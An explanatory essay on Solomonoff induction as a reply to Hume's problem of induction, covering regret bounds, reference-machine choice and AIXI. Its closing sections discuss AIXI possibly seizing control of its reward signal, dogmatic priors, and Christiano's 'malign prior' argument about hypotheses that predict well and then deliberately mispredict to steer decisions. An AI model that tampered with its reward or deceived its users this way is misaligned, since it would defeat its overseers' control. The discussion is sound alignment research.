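# Solomonoff induction and simplicity priors as answers to Hume's problem in AI alignment

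## Hume's problem and a prior over all programs

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the source of a stream of data and gives short programs more initial weight than long ones. It then discards the programs that get the observed data wrong and uses the rest to make the forecast. The theory bears on a question that the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised in 1739: what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones?

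Machine learning depends on that expectation because a trained system meets inputs that were not in its training data. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, also depends on it, because developers can inspect a system's behaviour in only some of the situations it will face. Alignment theorists have used Solomonoff's predictor as a model of ideal reasoning, both on its own and as part of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent.

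### Hume's argument

Hume's example was bread. Loaves of a certain appearance have nourished everyone who ate them, and people expect the next such loaf to do the same. Hume asked what reasoning connects the record to the expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument in premises, which come down to these:

1. Every argument is either a priori, resting on reasoning alone, or empirical, resting on observation.
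2. The inference from past loaves to the next loaf presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Philosophers call this the uniformity principle.
3. A priori reasoning establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and anyone can deny the uniformity principle without contradiction.
4. Every empirical argument for the uniformity principle presupposes that principle, and an argument may not presuppose its own conclusion.
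5. Therefore no argument supports the uniformity principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one.

Hume rejected a priori justifications of induction because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". His charge of circularity applies to the reply most people give first, that induction has worked well so far. It has, but that record is a reason to trust induction tomorrow only if we already take the past as a guide to the future.

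Hume thought we expect bread to nourish us because of custom, a kind of instinct, and he did not advise anyone to stop expecting it. Scholars still dispute whether he thought this inference was unjustified or only that reasoning does not produce it, though most readers have taken him to be a sceptic.

Hume's argument may have a gap. A poisonous loaf is conceivable, but that does not make it likely, so a priori reasoning might still show that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. Probabilistic theories of induction try to use this gap. They need probabilities that hold before any observation, and the difficulty becomes how to choose them.

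### Counting the candidates

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version of the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning for a learner that treats all possibilities alike. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k values to each of n points, and the learner sees its values at m of them. Exactly k^(n−m) functions fit what the learner saw. For any unseen point and any value, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions take that value there, so the learner must consider every value equally likely.

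In the worked case, a function's inputs and values are both integers from 0 to 18. The learner observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 and has to guess f(0). Almost anyone would guess 0, but 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and 19^15 of them give each possible value of f(0). A statistician who began with equal belief in every function would therefore still assign probability 1/19 to each value, the same as before seeing the data.

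One of the rivals is x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with arithmetic modulo 19. It fits all three observations and gives f(0) = 9. Family size alone can't justify choosing f(x) = x over this rival. A student of statistics might favor f(x) = x because it belongs to a small family, the 361 straight lines, whereas the rival comes from the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and a large family will fit three points by luck. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the rival also belongs to a family of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which does not include f(x) = x. That family looks contrived, but its size is no different from that of the straight lines. A small family protects the learner against lucky fits, but the learner needs some other basis for choosing among small families. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the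 data equally well.

The same count applies to a learner who tries to acquire the bias from experience, for example by noticing that straight lines tended to work on earlier problems. A list of N problems is itself a function from each problem's number to its solution, so after m solved problems, every possible solution to the next one has an equal share of the remaining candidates. This is an arithmetic version of Hume's charge that justifying induction by experience is circular. Evolution does not avoid the problem either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each wired to compute one function, in which only those that answer correctly on 4, 8 and 11 survive. If the starting population contained all functions in equal proportion, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day.

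The theorem shows that a learner who predicts better than chance relies on assumptions that did not come from the data. It does not show that the world is equally likely to follow any function. Giving every function equal weight is itself a prior, and a peculiar one, because it amounts to certainty that the value at one point carries no information about the value at another.

### From equal programs to unequal outputs

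Solomonoff also started from a uniform distribution, but applied it to the programs given to a universal computer rather than directly to the data. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, points out that the no-free-lunch theorems start from a uniform distribution too. In Solomonoff's theory, the universal computer turns the programs into data, and this step is enough to escape the theorems' negative result.

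The reference machine is a universal computer, which can simulate any other computer when given a suitable interpreter. It reads a program, which is a string of bits, and writes its output one symbol at a time without erasing. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x. A string of one million ones has low complexity because a short program can produce it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that outputs it is much shorter than the record itself. Using a different reference machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every x.

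Now let fair coin flips supply the program. A particular program of length ℓ turns up at the start of the input with probability 2^(−ℓ). The universal prior of x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum counts only minimal programs, those that would no longer produce x if bits were cut off the end. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains why indifference among programs becomes a preference for short ones. Among all bit strings of a large length L, 2^(L−ℓ) begin with a given program of length ℓ, because the other L−ℓ bits are free, and all of these strings produce x. Half as many begin with a program one bit longer. The shortest program therefore contributes most of the sum, and M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)). *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*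 (Hutter, 2009) gives the error in the exponent as at most on the order of the logarithm of x's length.

Predictions come from conditioning. The probability that symbol b follows the data x is

M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x).

The probability that b comes next is the share of weight belonging to programs that print b next, among all programs whose output agrees with the data so far. Some programs print nothing more after x, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than 1. No computer can calculate M exactly, but a computer can approach it from below.

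In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff introduced the idea of setting prior probabilities by the lengths of inputs to a universal machine, but conceded in the abstract that the paper contained few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, supplied the rigour in his January 1971 dissertation, published in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010). No program can list all and only the computable probability distributions, so Levin enlarged the collection to include every distribution that a computer can approximate from below, even if its probabilities sum to less than 1. A program can list this larger collection, and a weighted average of all its members also belongs to it.

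M also equals, up to a constant factor, Levin's mixture of all these distributions, in which each distribution ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)). Every computable hypothesis has positive weight, but complicated ones have very little.

### A thousand ones

Suppose a predictor has seen 1,000 symbols, all of them 1. Two programs that fit this data are "print 1 forever" and "print 1 up to position 1,000, then print 0 forever". If, for illustration, the first takes 20 bits on the reference machine and the second takes 32, the second is longer because it must contain the number 1,000 and an instruction to change.

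Both programs reproduce the data perfectly, so the odds between them depend only on the prior. Their weights are 2^(−20) and 2^(−32), which gives odds of 2^12 to 1, or 4,096 to 1, in favour of "print 1 forever". These odds are the same after a thousand observations as they were before the first. The observations did eliminate other programs, such as those that switch at position 10 or position 700, which is why confidence in another 1 grows as the run gets longer.

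The switching program resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. In the version in Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), an object is "grue" if it is green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has examined fits "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well. Hutter's 2009 version put the change at 2020. Emeralds have stayed green since, which refutes that version but not those with dates still in the future.

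Goodman argued that whether grue is more complicated than green depends on which words a language treats as basic. He defined "bleen" as blue before the date and green afterwards. In a language whose basic words are grue and bleen, "all emeralds are grue" is the short sentence, and "all emeralds are green" becomes "all emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards". Solomonoff's prior measures the difference in complexity, 12 bits in the example, but that figure holds relative to a reference machine on which short programs can express constancy.

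Hutter proved that, under the universal prior, the probability of a 0 after a run of n ones is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n.

- **The probability is at least that large.** Take any program that prints n ones. Put in front of it a short wrapper and the shortest code for n, with the instruction to run the program until n symbols have appeared, then print 0 and stop. The new program is longer by K(n) bits plus a constant. So for every bit of weight behind the n ones, a fraction of about 2^(−K(n)) of it reappears behind a 0.
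- **It is at most that large.** The strings "n ones and then a 0", for different n, exclude one another, so their prior probabilities sum to at most 1. Any list of probabilities over the numbers that a short program can approximate from below stays under a constant times 2^(−K(n)). Dividing by M of the n ones changes little, because "print 1 forever" keeps that quantity above a fixed floor.

For most n this probability is no more than 1/n, close to the 1/(n+2) given by the rule Pierre-Simon Laplace derived for repeated trials. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of a 0 after 1,000 ones is 1 in 1,002. The two methods differ in the probability they assign to general laws. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that *every* future symbol is a 1 stays at zero however long the run, because his prior spreads probability over a continuum of possible frequencies and gives none to the exact value 1. The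 universal prior gives "Print 1 forever" positive weight from the start, so evidence can confirm it.

K(n) also rises and falls irregularly as n grows. Rathmanner and Hutter note that because 1,000,000 is simpler than 982,093, the universal prior assigns a higher probability to a 0 after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. They defend these spikes in probability as reasonable caution about round numbers, and add that a reasoner who has lost exact count would average them out. The defence seems a little generous, but the spikes do limited damage because the probabilities of a 0 after n ones have a finite sum over all n. Hutter conjectured in 2009 that the spikes would remain even if the probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1.

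### A guarantee that needs no assumption about the data

The main theorem in favour of such a prior compares predictors by their log loss. At each step, a predictor's loss in bits is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that appeared. Because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply, its total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability it gave to x as a whole. The regret of one predictor against another is its total loss minus the other's on the same data.

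Let predictor i give x the probability μᵢ(x), let w(i) be its prior weight, and let ξ(x) be the weighted sum over all predictors. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a derivation that takes two lines:

ξ(x) = Σⱼ w(j) μⱼ(x) ≥ w(i) μᵢ(x)

regret against i = log [ μᵢ(x) / ξ(x) ] ≤ −log w(i)

The inequality in the upper line is called dominance. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for each member, the mixture gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the member gives it. For the universal prior, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) states this result as a bound on regret, where the regret against any rival is at most the length in bits of the program that makes the reference machine imitate that rival.

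Solomonoff's predictor can therefore lose at most 20 bits more than "print 1 forever" does, over a sequence of any length. It follows that on an endless run of ones, the probabilities it assigns to wrong symbols add up to at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14. If the switching program is right instead, and the two programs hold nearly all the surviving weight, the predictor loses about 20 bits over the thousand ones, another 12 at position 1,001 when the 0 appears, and almost nothing afterwards. The total is about 32 bits, the length of the switching program.

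The bound holds for every sequence, including one chosen by an adversary to make the predictor perform badly. Since the total regret allowed is fixed, the average regret per symbol shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. But the bound only limits the mixture's loss relative to that of the programs in it. No program of modest length predicts a series of fair coin tosses well, and neither does the mixture. The bound also limits only the total regret, so a large loss can occur at any single step, as the 12-bit loss did.

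The proof is a priori and assumes nothing about nature, as Hume asked, but it only establishes how predictors compare and leaves open whether the next loaf of bread will nourish. The proof also doesn't depend on simplicity. It holds for any positive weights that sum to at most 1, including weights that favor the switching program, at 2^(−20), over "print 1 forever", at 2^(−32).

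## Whether the universal prior answers Hume

Since the regret bound doesn't depend on simplicity, it gives nobody a reason, on its own, to expect another 1. Advocates of Solomonoff induction claim more for the theory. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, in a textbook passage that Sterkenburg quotes, write that it "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. Rathmanner and Hutter think it settles how to reason inductively in much the sense that classical logic settles how to reason deductively. The advocates' case comes down to five premises:

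1. Every question about the unobserved amounts to a question about how a sequence continues, and a rational reasoner answers it by conditioning a prior on the data.
2. A prior over all programs leads to good predictions wherever good prediction is possible.
3. Nobody can compute this prior, but real reasoners can approximate it.
4. The choice of reference machine makes no lasting difference, so the prior is objective.
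5. The prior predicts well because it favours short programs. This vindicates Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

Critics mostly don't dispute the claim that induction problems can be recast as sequence prediction. For instance, one can turn a classification problem into a sequence by writing down each item followed by its class, then a new item, and asking what comes next. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) notes that something like the state of the stock market can be written in binary in many ways, and that predictions depend on which one we pick. He sets this worry aside for a more direct one about the reference machine.

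### Reliability and optimality

Rathmanner and Hutter answer the no-free-lunch theorems by arguing that treating all data sets as equally likely is absurd, because our world is plainly full of structure and assuming structure has worked well. The assumption has worked well, but using its past success to justify induction is itself inductive, and Hume ruled that out. A reply to Hume has to rest instead on the theorems about the universal prior, which support two different claims.

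One possible answer to Hume is that the universal prior is reliable. If some computable process generates the data, whether deterministic or random, then with probability 1 the universal predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones. This follows from dominance and a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. The assumption that the process is computable is very weak, since it allows the switching program and every other computable version of grue. But it is still a claim about nature that anyone can deny without contradiction, so Hume's argument applies to it as it did to the uniformity principle.

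The other claim is that the universal predictor is optimal, in the sense that it does nearly as well as any rival in its pool, whatever produces the data. The regret bound establishes this. For example, if a coin's bias is a number that no program can compute, then no program describes the coin exactly. But Laplace's rule is a short program whose estimates converge on the bias, and the universal predictor does almost as well.

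The argument from optimality resembles Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. He accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, but tried to show that it will succeed if any method does. His rule was to assume that an event will continue at its observed frequency, which works whenever that frequency settles to a limit. Sterkenburg finds this version unconvincing but thinks the strategy is more promising when a method is compared with all the prediction methods we could use.

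Gerhard Schurz has developed a similar strategy, called meta-induction, which applies induction to prediction methods and trusts them according to their track records. A Bayesian mixture does this by multiplying each predictor's weight, after every symbol, by the probability that predictor gave the symbol, then rescaling the weights. If one predictor gave the symbol a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.3, the odds between them shift threefold toward the first. A fortune-teller who kept being right would soon have nearly all the weight.

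This is a reason to adopt a policy, and it doesn't presuppose that the future resembles the past. It doesn't give Hume the argument he asked for, from past loaves of bread to the next one, but a policy that does nearly as well as every available alternative would still be valuable if we can follow it.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam published a proof directed at Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal inductive logic. Putnam required an inductive method to be computable and to eventually pick up every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

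For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one symbol at a time by computing the probability that the predictor gives to a 1, then writing 0 if that probability is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never gives the symbol that comes next a probability above ½, so it loses at least one bit on every symbol. The program that prints the sequence loses nothing, so the predictor's regret against that program grows without limit.

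The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. Laplace's rule first assigns probability ½ to a 1, so the recipe makes the first bit 0. The rule then assigns probability 1/3 to a 1, so the second bit is 1. The probability returns to ½, so the third bit is 0. Continuing this way produces 010101…. Adding a program for this pattern to the predictor's pool fixes this failure, but the enlarged predictor has a diagonal sequence of its own.

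A mixture of all computable predictors is therefore not a computable predictor. This is a problem for the optimality claim, which was supposed to justify choosing one of the methods we could use.

Levin's enlarged collection of distributions avoids the contradiction the same way computer scientists avoid a similar one about functions. If a program could list exactly the computable functions that give an answer for every number, we could compute a new function whose value at n is one more than the nth function's value at n. This function would also give an answer for every number, but it would differ from every function on the list, which contradicts the assumption that the list was complete. The contradiction disappears if the list also includes programs that run forever on some numbers. The new function can then appear on the list, say in place k, because it has no value at k.

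The members of Levin's collection are semimeasures. A semimeasure ν assigns probabilities that may leak away as a string grows:

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x).

The universal prior dominates every member of this collection and still belongs to it.

That works for the prior but not for the predictions. A prediction is a ratio, M(xb)/M(x), so its estimate can go up or down even while the estimates of both numbers rise. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that no computer can approach the predictions from below, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. If a computer could, it could search for a run of ones long enough that its estimate for another 1 exceeds ½. The search must end, because the universal predictor learns the pattern "all ones". The computer then writes down that run followed by a 0, searches for a further run of ones that brings the estimate above ½ again, adds that run and another 0, and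 continues. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives a 1 a probability above ½ every time a 0 comes. It would therefore never learn the sequence, which contradicts its reliability.

The predictions satisfy only a weaker condition. A computer can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Widening the pool to all predictors that meet this condition does not help, because Putnam's argument applies again at that level and every level above it.

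### Whether an approximation is good enough

Advocates answer that the universal predictor is, in Solomonoff's phrase, a "gold standard". Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess. Searching every line of play to the end would give optimal moves but is infeasible, yet Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a truncated search.

The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks. A truncated search can still play very good chess, but any computable approximation of the universal predictor fails on some computable pattern, and success on all of them was the reason to favor the predictor. Anyone who uses the estimates must also decide when to stop computing and make a prediction. If a program could make that decision, Putnam's proof applies to the whole procedure. If no program could, no computer can carry out the procedure. Sterkenburg adds that every computable method counts as an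 approximation of the universal predictor for some choice of machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable method.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that an approximation can keep part of the guarantee. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each program prefix of n bits a fraction 2^(−n) of the computing time. This approximation competes with every predictor that is both short and fast, but the running time it needs grows exponentially with the predictor's length. Competing with a 20-bit predictor takes about a million times that predictor's own running time. This is impractical, but the guarantee is definite and covers more than most statistical methods offer.

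### The choice of reference machine

The invariance theorem is the usual defence of the claim that the prior is objective. Let U and V be two reference machines. Because U is universal, some interpreter makes it run programs written for V. If the interpreter is c bits long, then for every string x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The same reasoning works in the other direction with a different constant, so the two universal priors never differ by more than a fixed factor, however long the data sequence is.

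This is more reassuring when we fix two machines and let the data grow, because the difference in complexity per symbol then shrinks to zero. But if the data are fixed first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like.

In the example of 1,000 ones, the constant can be large enough to reverse the prediction. On the original machine, "print 1 forever" took 20 bits and the switching program took 32. A second machine reads the first bit of its program. If that bit is 0, the machine prints 1,000 ones and then zeros forever. If it is 1, the machine runs the remaining bits as the original machine would. The second machine is also universal, since it can run every old program by adding one bit. But the switching program now takes 1 bit and "print 1 forever" takes 21. After 1,000 ones, the odds are 2^20 to 1, about a million to one, that the next symbol is a 0.

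If the next symbol is a 1, this predictor loses about 20 bits, discards the switching program and expects more ones from then on. Advocates see this as how the method should work, because a bad choice of machine causes only a limited loss and the data correct it. But for any finite record, someone can build a machine that puts the switch at the next symbol. Rathmanner and Hutter concede this for short sequences and recommend making the sequence long by putting all our background knowledge, perhaps the whole of science, before the data. That helps once we have settled on a machine, but it doesn't help us choose one, because the whole of science is also a finite record.

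Advocates need a reason to call the first machine natural and the second contrived. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that there is no agreed formal definition of a natural machine. Past success can't provide the reason either, because both machines fit the past equally well. Goodman made this point about green and grue.

Neth grants that long-run convergence might make universal priors objective enough. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so they agree about which events have probability zero. After Neth rescales the priors so that no probability is lost, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that, with probability 1 according to either prior, their largest disagreement about any event shrinks to zero as both are updated on the same data. He objects that advocates rely on this convergence when critics ask about the choice of machine, and on computable approximations when critics ask about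 incomputability, and that these two replies conflict.

A computable prior gives its own diagonal sequence probability zero, since it never gives that sequence's next symbol a probability above ½. Two computable approximations of the universal prior may have different diagonal sequences, and each may give positive probability to the one the other excludes, in which case the convergence theorem does not apply. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something another excludes, it must also give positive probability to the two priors *polarizing*, meaning that shared evidence drives them towards maximal disagreement.

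In a crude example, one reasoner is certain that a fair coin produces the data, while a second divides belief equally between the fair coin and "0 forever". After 20 zeros, the second reasoner favors "0 forever" by about a million to one. The first still gives "0 forever" a probability of zero and the next 0 a probability of ½, so more zeros widen the gap between them.

An advocate could require all acceptable approximations to exclude the same events. But then they would all rule out some computable patterns before any data came in, and the theory was meant to avoid such assumptions. Or the advocate could say that the true prior is the incomputable one and the approximation is only a calculating tool. Neth doubts that any physical agent, human or artificial, could hold an incomputable prior. I think that doubt is reasonable, although it depends on what it means for an agent to have a prior,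 which is unsettled. Neth's argument also shows only that convergence is not guaranteed, so two sensible approximations might still agree on every sequence anyone will ever meet.

### What simplicity contributes

Sterkenburg mainly argues against the claim that the predictor succeeds because it favors short programs. Sterkenburg (2018) had already concluded in *Universal prediction* that the theory does not justify Occam's razor. The proofs of reliability and optimality use only dominance, which any positive weights provide.

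The universal prior need not even be described as a preference for short programs. Instead of feeding the reference machine fair coin flips, one can feed it flips of a coin that lands 1 nine times in ten. A program's weight then depends on how many ones and zeros it contains, not just on its length. Sterkenburg shows that, across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin yields exactly the same class of priors as the fair one. Any computable prior also favours simplicity by some measure, because there is a code that gives its most probable strings the shortest descriptions.

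A weak form of Occam's razor survives. Positive weights on infinitely many hypotheses can't sum to 1 unless nearly all of them are tiny. If a program can compute the weights, no hypothesis gets more than a constant times 2^(−K), where K is its complexity, so a computable prior must give very complicated hypotheses very little weight. But this doesn't usefully constrain the choice between "print 1 forever" and a switching program that is 12 bits longer, the choice Hume and Goodman were asking about.

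### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, accept much of this criticism. They agree that "simplicity" can stand for any preference, and they replace it with accessibility, which they take from Schurz. A method is accessible if a reasoner could find it from its current position. "Always predict 1" is accessible because it is short, and a well-known learning algorithm is accessible because anyone can download it. A predictor whose code contains next year's sporting results is not accessible.

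Accessibility here means how short a pointer to a piece of information can be. The full text of *Hamlet* is a long pointer to the play, and a compressed file is a shorter one. For someone with an internet connection, a one-line download command is enough. The reasoner's *information vantage point* is everything that such pointers can draw on. Formally, it is a reference machine together with a string q that programs can consult.

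Write M(x; q) for the universal prior of x when programs can read q, and M(x; p, q) when they can also read p, the code of a rival predictor. The main theorem states that on any data x

regret against the rival ≤ log₂ [ M(x; p, q) / M(x; q) ] + a constant.

The logarithm measures how much information the rival's code holds about the data beyond what is in q. If reading the code would make the data 1,024 times as probable, the rival's advantage is at most 10 bits plus the constant. The bound holds because a program that can read the rival's code can also run it, so the rival's probability for x is at most a constant times M(x; p). Letting programs read q as well lowers M(x; p) by at most another constant factor, because they can ignore q. Dividing by M(x; q) and taking logarithms gives the bound.

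The older bound increases with the full length of the rival's code. If a rival consists of a short algorithm and infinitely many random bits unrelated to the data, its code is infinitely long, so the older bound places no limit on regret, while the new one stays small.

By a second theorem, a program of r bits, even one that uses coin flips, produces code that holds on average at most about r bits of information about the data beyond what is in q. A reasoner therefore has no short recipe for a predictor that would reliably beat the universal one by much. To apply this to human engineers, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that physical processes, including those in the engineers' brains, are computable. The argument therefore again depends on an assumption about nature, though now about the people who make predictors rather than the source of the data.

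This is the best available reply to Sterkenburg, because it explains why a reasoner should weight some programs more than others without claiming that the world is simple. It also makes the question about machines much less important, because a reasoner with access to a better machine can store an interpreter for that machine in q and reach it with a short pointer.

The constant still depends on the reference machine. On the machine that prints the switch with a 1-bit program, the predictor would still predict a 0 after 1,000 ones, whatever q contained, and the 20-bit loss would not exceed the constant. Ebtekar and colleagues say one can choose a machine that keeps their constants small, which seems right for a reasoner with ordinary tools. But a reasoner whose tools all made grue-like patterns easy to express could cite the same theorem in support of grue.

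Like the original regret bound, the theorem does not guarantee accuracy. It also assumes unlimited computation. For each predictor that can actually be run, Putnam's recipe still gives a computable rival that beats it by an unlimited margin. Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between data and computing time to other work.

### Induction relative to assumptions

Many Bayesians never expected a universal prior. De Canson's *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (2025) describes Colin Howson's *Hume's Problem* (2000) as the classic defence of their view. Howson took the problem to be one of "characterising soundness for inductive inferences". Deductive logic determines what follows from premises but doesn't supply them, and on this view probability theory does the same for induction. The prior represents the reasoner's assumptions, which no argument justifies absolutely.

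Rathmanner and Hutter's comparison with classical logic puts them close to Howson, except that they also want logic to supply the starting point. The difficulties over the reference machine favour Howson on this point, because choosing a machine is a way of choosing assumptions, and the theorems don't determine which machine to choose.

De Canson argues that Howson's solution fails by Howson's own standards. De Canson takes the problem to be how to revise one's system of beliefs in light of new particulars, and Howson's answer to be conditioning. De Canson contends that this answer rests on a widely accepted mistake about justification. If de Canson is right, a reasoner who has settled on a prior still needs a reason to update it by Bayesian conditioning.

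The regret bound gives a partial reason to update by conditioning. It applies to the sequence of predictions that conditioning produces, and a reasoner who starts from the universal prior but revises it by some other rule has no such guarantee. The bound therefore supports adopting the prior and the updating rule together, in advance, but only for someone who wants to keep total log loss close to that of the best rival predictor.

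## AIXI and the argument that the universal prior is malign

Low total log loss is a sensible aim for a system that only predicts. When predictions guide actions, some matter far more than others, and the actions partly determine which data come next. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory to agents that act with AIXI, an ideal agent that picks the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior over environments.

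### How AIXI chooses

AIXI and its environment take turns. At each step the agent sends an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is now a program that reads the agent's actions and writes percepts, and short programs start with more weight, as before. Let h be the history so far, and let ξ(e | h, a) be the probability that the weighted mixture of programs gives to percept e if the agent takes action a. AIXI takes the action with the largest value of

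Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [ (1 − γ) r + γ V(hae) ],

where V(hae) is the largest Q available at the next step, once a and e have joined the history. The sum runs over every percept that might follow. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. Because V contains the same formula one step further on, AIXI's plan already includes how it would respond to whatever it learns.

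Suppose button A always pays 0.5. AIXI has never pressed button B, and it gives equal probability to B always paying 1 and B always paying 0. With γ = 0.9, pressing A forever is worth 0.5. Pressing B once and then staying with the better button is worth 1 if B pays and 0.45 if it doesn't, which averages 0.725. So AIXI tries B without a separate instruction to explore.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Another agent may do better in a particular environment.

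Alignment theorists use AIXI as a model of a very capable agent because its definition puts no limit on computing power (AIXI is as incomputable as the prior) and assumes little about the environment. The definition covers environments that the agent can't fully observe and in which some mistakes are permanent. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) also treat AIXI as an idealisation of the simplicity bias of large neural networks. If AIXI would do something harmful, greater intelligence alone won't prevent it. For example, AIXI maximises the reward signal it receives, whatever its designers meant that signal to measure, so it may have reason to seize control of the signal.

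### A prior that stops AIXI exploring

A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so a contrived reference machine did only limited damage in the example of the thousand ones, where one more 1 refuted the switching program. An agent, however, gets evidence only about the actions it takes. Suppose AIXI also considers a third hypothesis about the buttons, that pressing B leads to a reward of 0 forever, whatever the agent does afterwards. If AIXI gives this hypothesis a probability above about 31%, pressing B is worth less than 0.5, so AIXI presses A instead. Pressing A never changes that probability, so AIXI keeps pressing A forever.

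Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a general version. Take any policy that a program can follow and any small number ε. Starting from an ordinary universal mixture ξ, they define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows the policy, and pays 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so the odds stay at 1/ε to 1 in favour of ν. If ε is 0.01, the odds are 100 to 1 and any deviation has an expected reward below 0.01. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above 0.01.

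Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Its reference machine is barely distorted by the standard of the invariance theorem, since it needs only about 7 extra bits to run the original machine's programs when ε is 0.01. A predictor would lose roughly that many bits in total, but an agent can lose almost all the reward it could have earned. In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI keeps earning a third of the possible reward, although tossing a coin would earn half. Its forecasts of its own rewards still become accurate, because it is wrong only about actions it never takes.

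They consider such machines unnatural, but as with grue, nobody has a definition that rules them out. Markus Müller tried to derive one from the lengths of the programs universal machines need to simulate each other, but found that the calculation does not converge.

A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Meulemans, Nasser, Wolczyk and colleagues mention Thompson sampling in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). With this method, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. But Ebtekar and Cohen point out that an agent that explores enough to be sure of learning the best policy must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

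### Christiano's argument

Leike and Hutter's agent fails because someone gave it a perverse reference machine. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an ordinary machine may not be safe either, because the prior contains programs whose inhabitants would mislead its user on purpose. He imagined people who feed the recording from a camera into a Solomonoff predictor and use its forecasts for economically significant decisions. His argument comes down to these premises:

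1. Some short programs compute whole universes with simple laws. In some of these universes reasoners evolve and gradually take control of most of what happens.
2. Some of the reasoners discover how simple their laws are, and infer that their behaviour affects the universal prior.
3. Some of them want influence over other universes, and anyone who makes decisions with the universal prior offers it.
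4. They can work out the simplest ways to read a string of bits out of their universe, and can control what those places contain.
5. They can work out which data streams feed important decisions, and imitate those streams. Their programs then match the user's data as well as an honest description of the camera does, but in fewer bits.
6. They predict correctly until a decision they care about, and then mispredict in order to steer it.

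If all six hold, most of the prior's weight may be on malign hypotheses by the time the user asks an important question. These are programs that predict well only because they contain reasoners with such a plan.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains why a malign hypothesis need not be longer than an honest one. The switching program needed 12 bits to encode its switch, but the code of a malign program doesn't have to describe the plan to mispredict. The program specifies only some laws, a starting state and a place to read from, and the plan arises among beings that the laws produce.

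Xu also estimates how short such a program could be. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. He allows about 4 bytes for the rules in a favourable language, 8 for the starting pattern and 2 for specifying which cell to read and when. He rounds this to 16 bytes and gives a range of 10 to 1,000. He compares this with at least a megabyte of information in the data that precede any important use of the universal prior. The 8 bytes are the least certain figure, because they rest on a guess that some pattern in an 8-by-8 square grows into intelligent life.

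Christiano also measured the reasoners' choices in bits. If a civilisation adopts this strategy with probability 1/1000, the choice adds only 10 bits to the description. He thought it plausible that, excluding programs that do nothing interesting, such civilisations begin with more than a millionth (20 bits) or a billionth (30 bits) of the prior's weight.

### Our camera or their choice of stream

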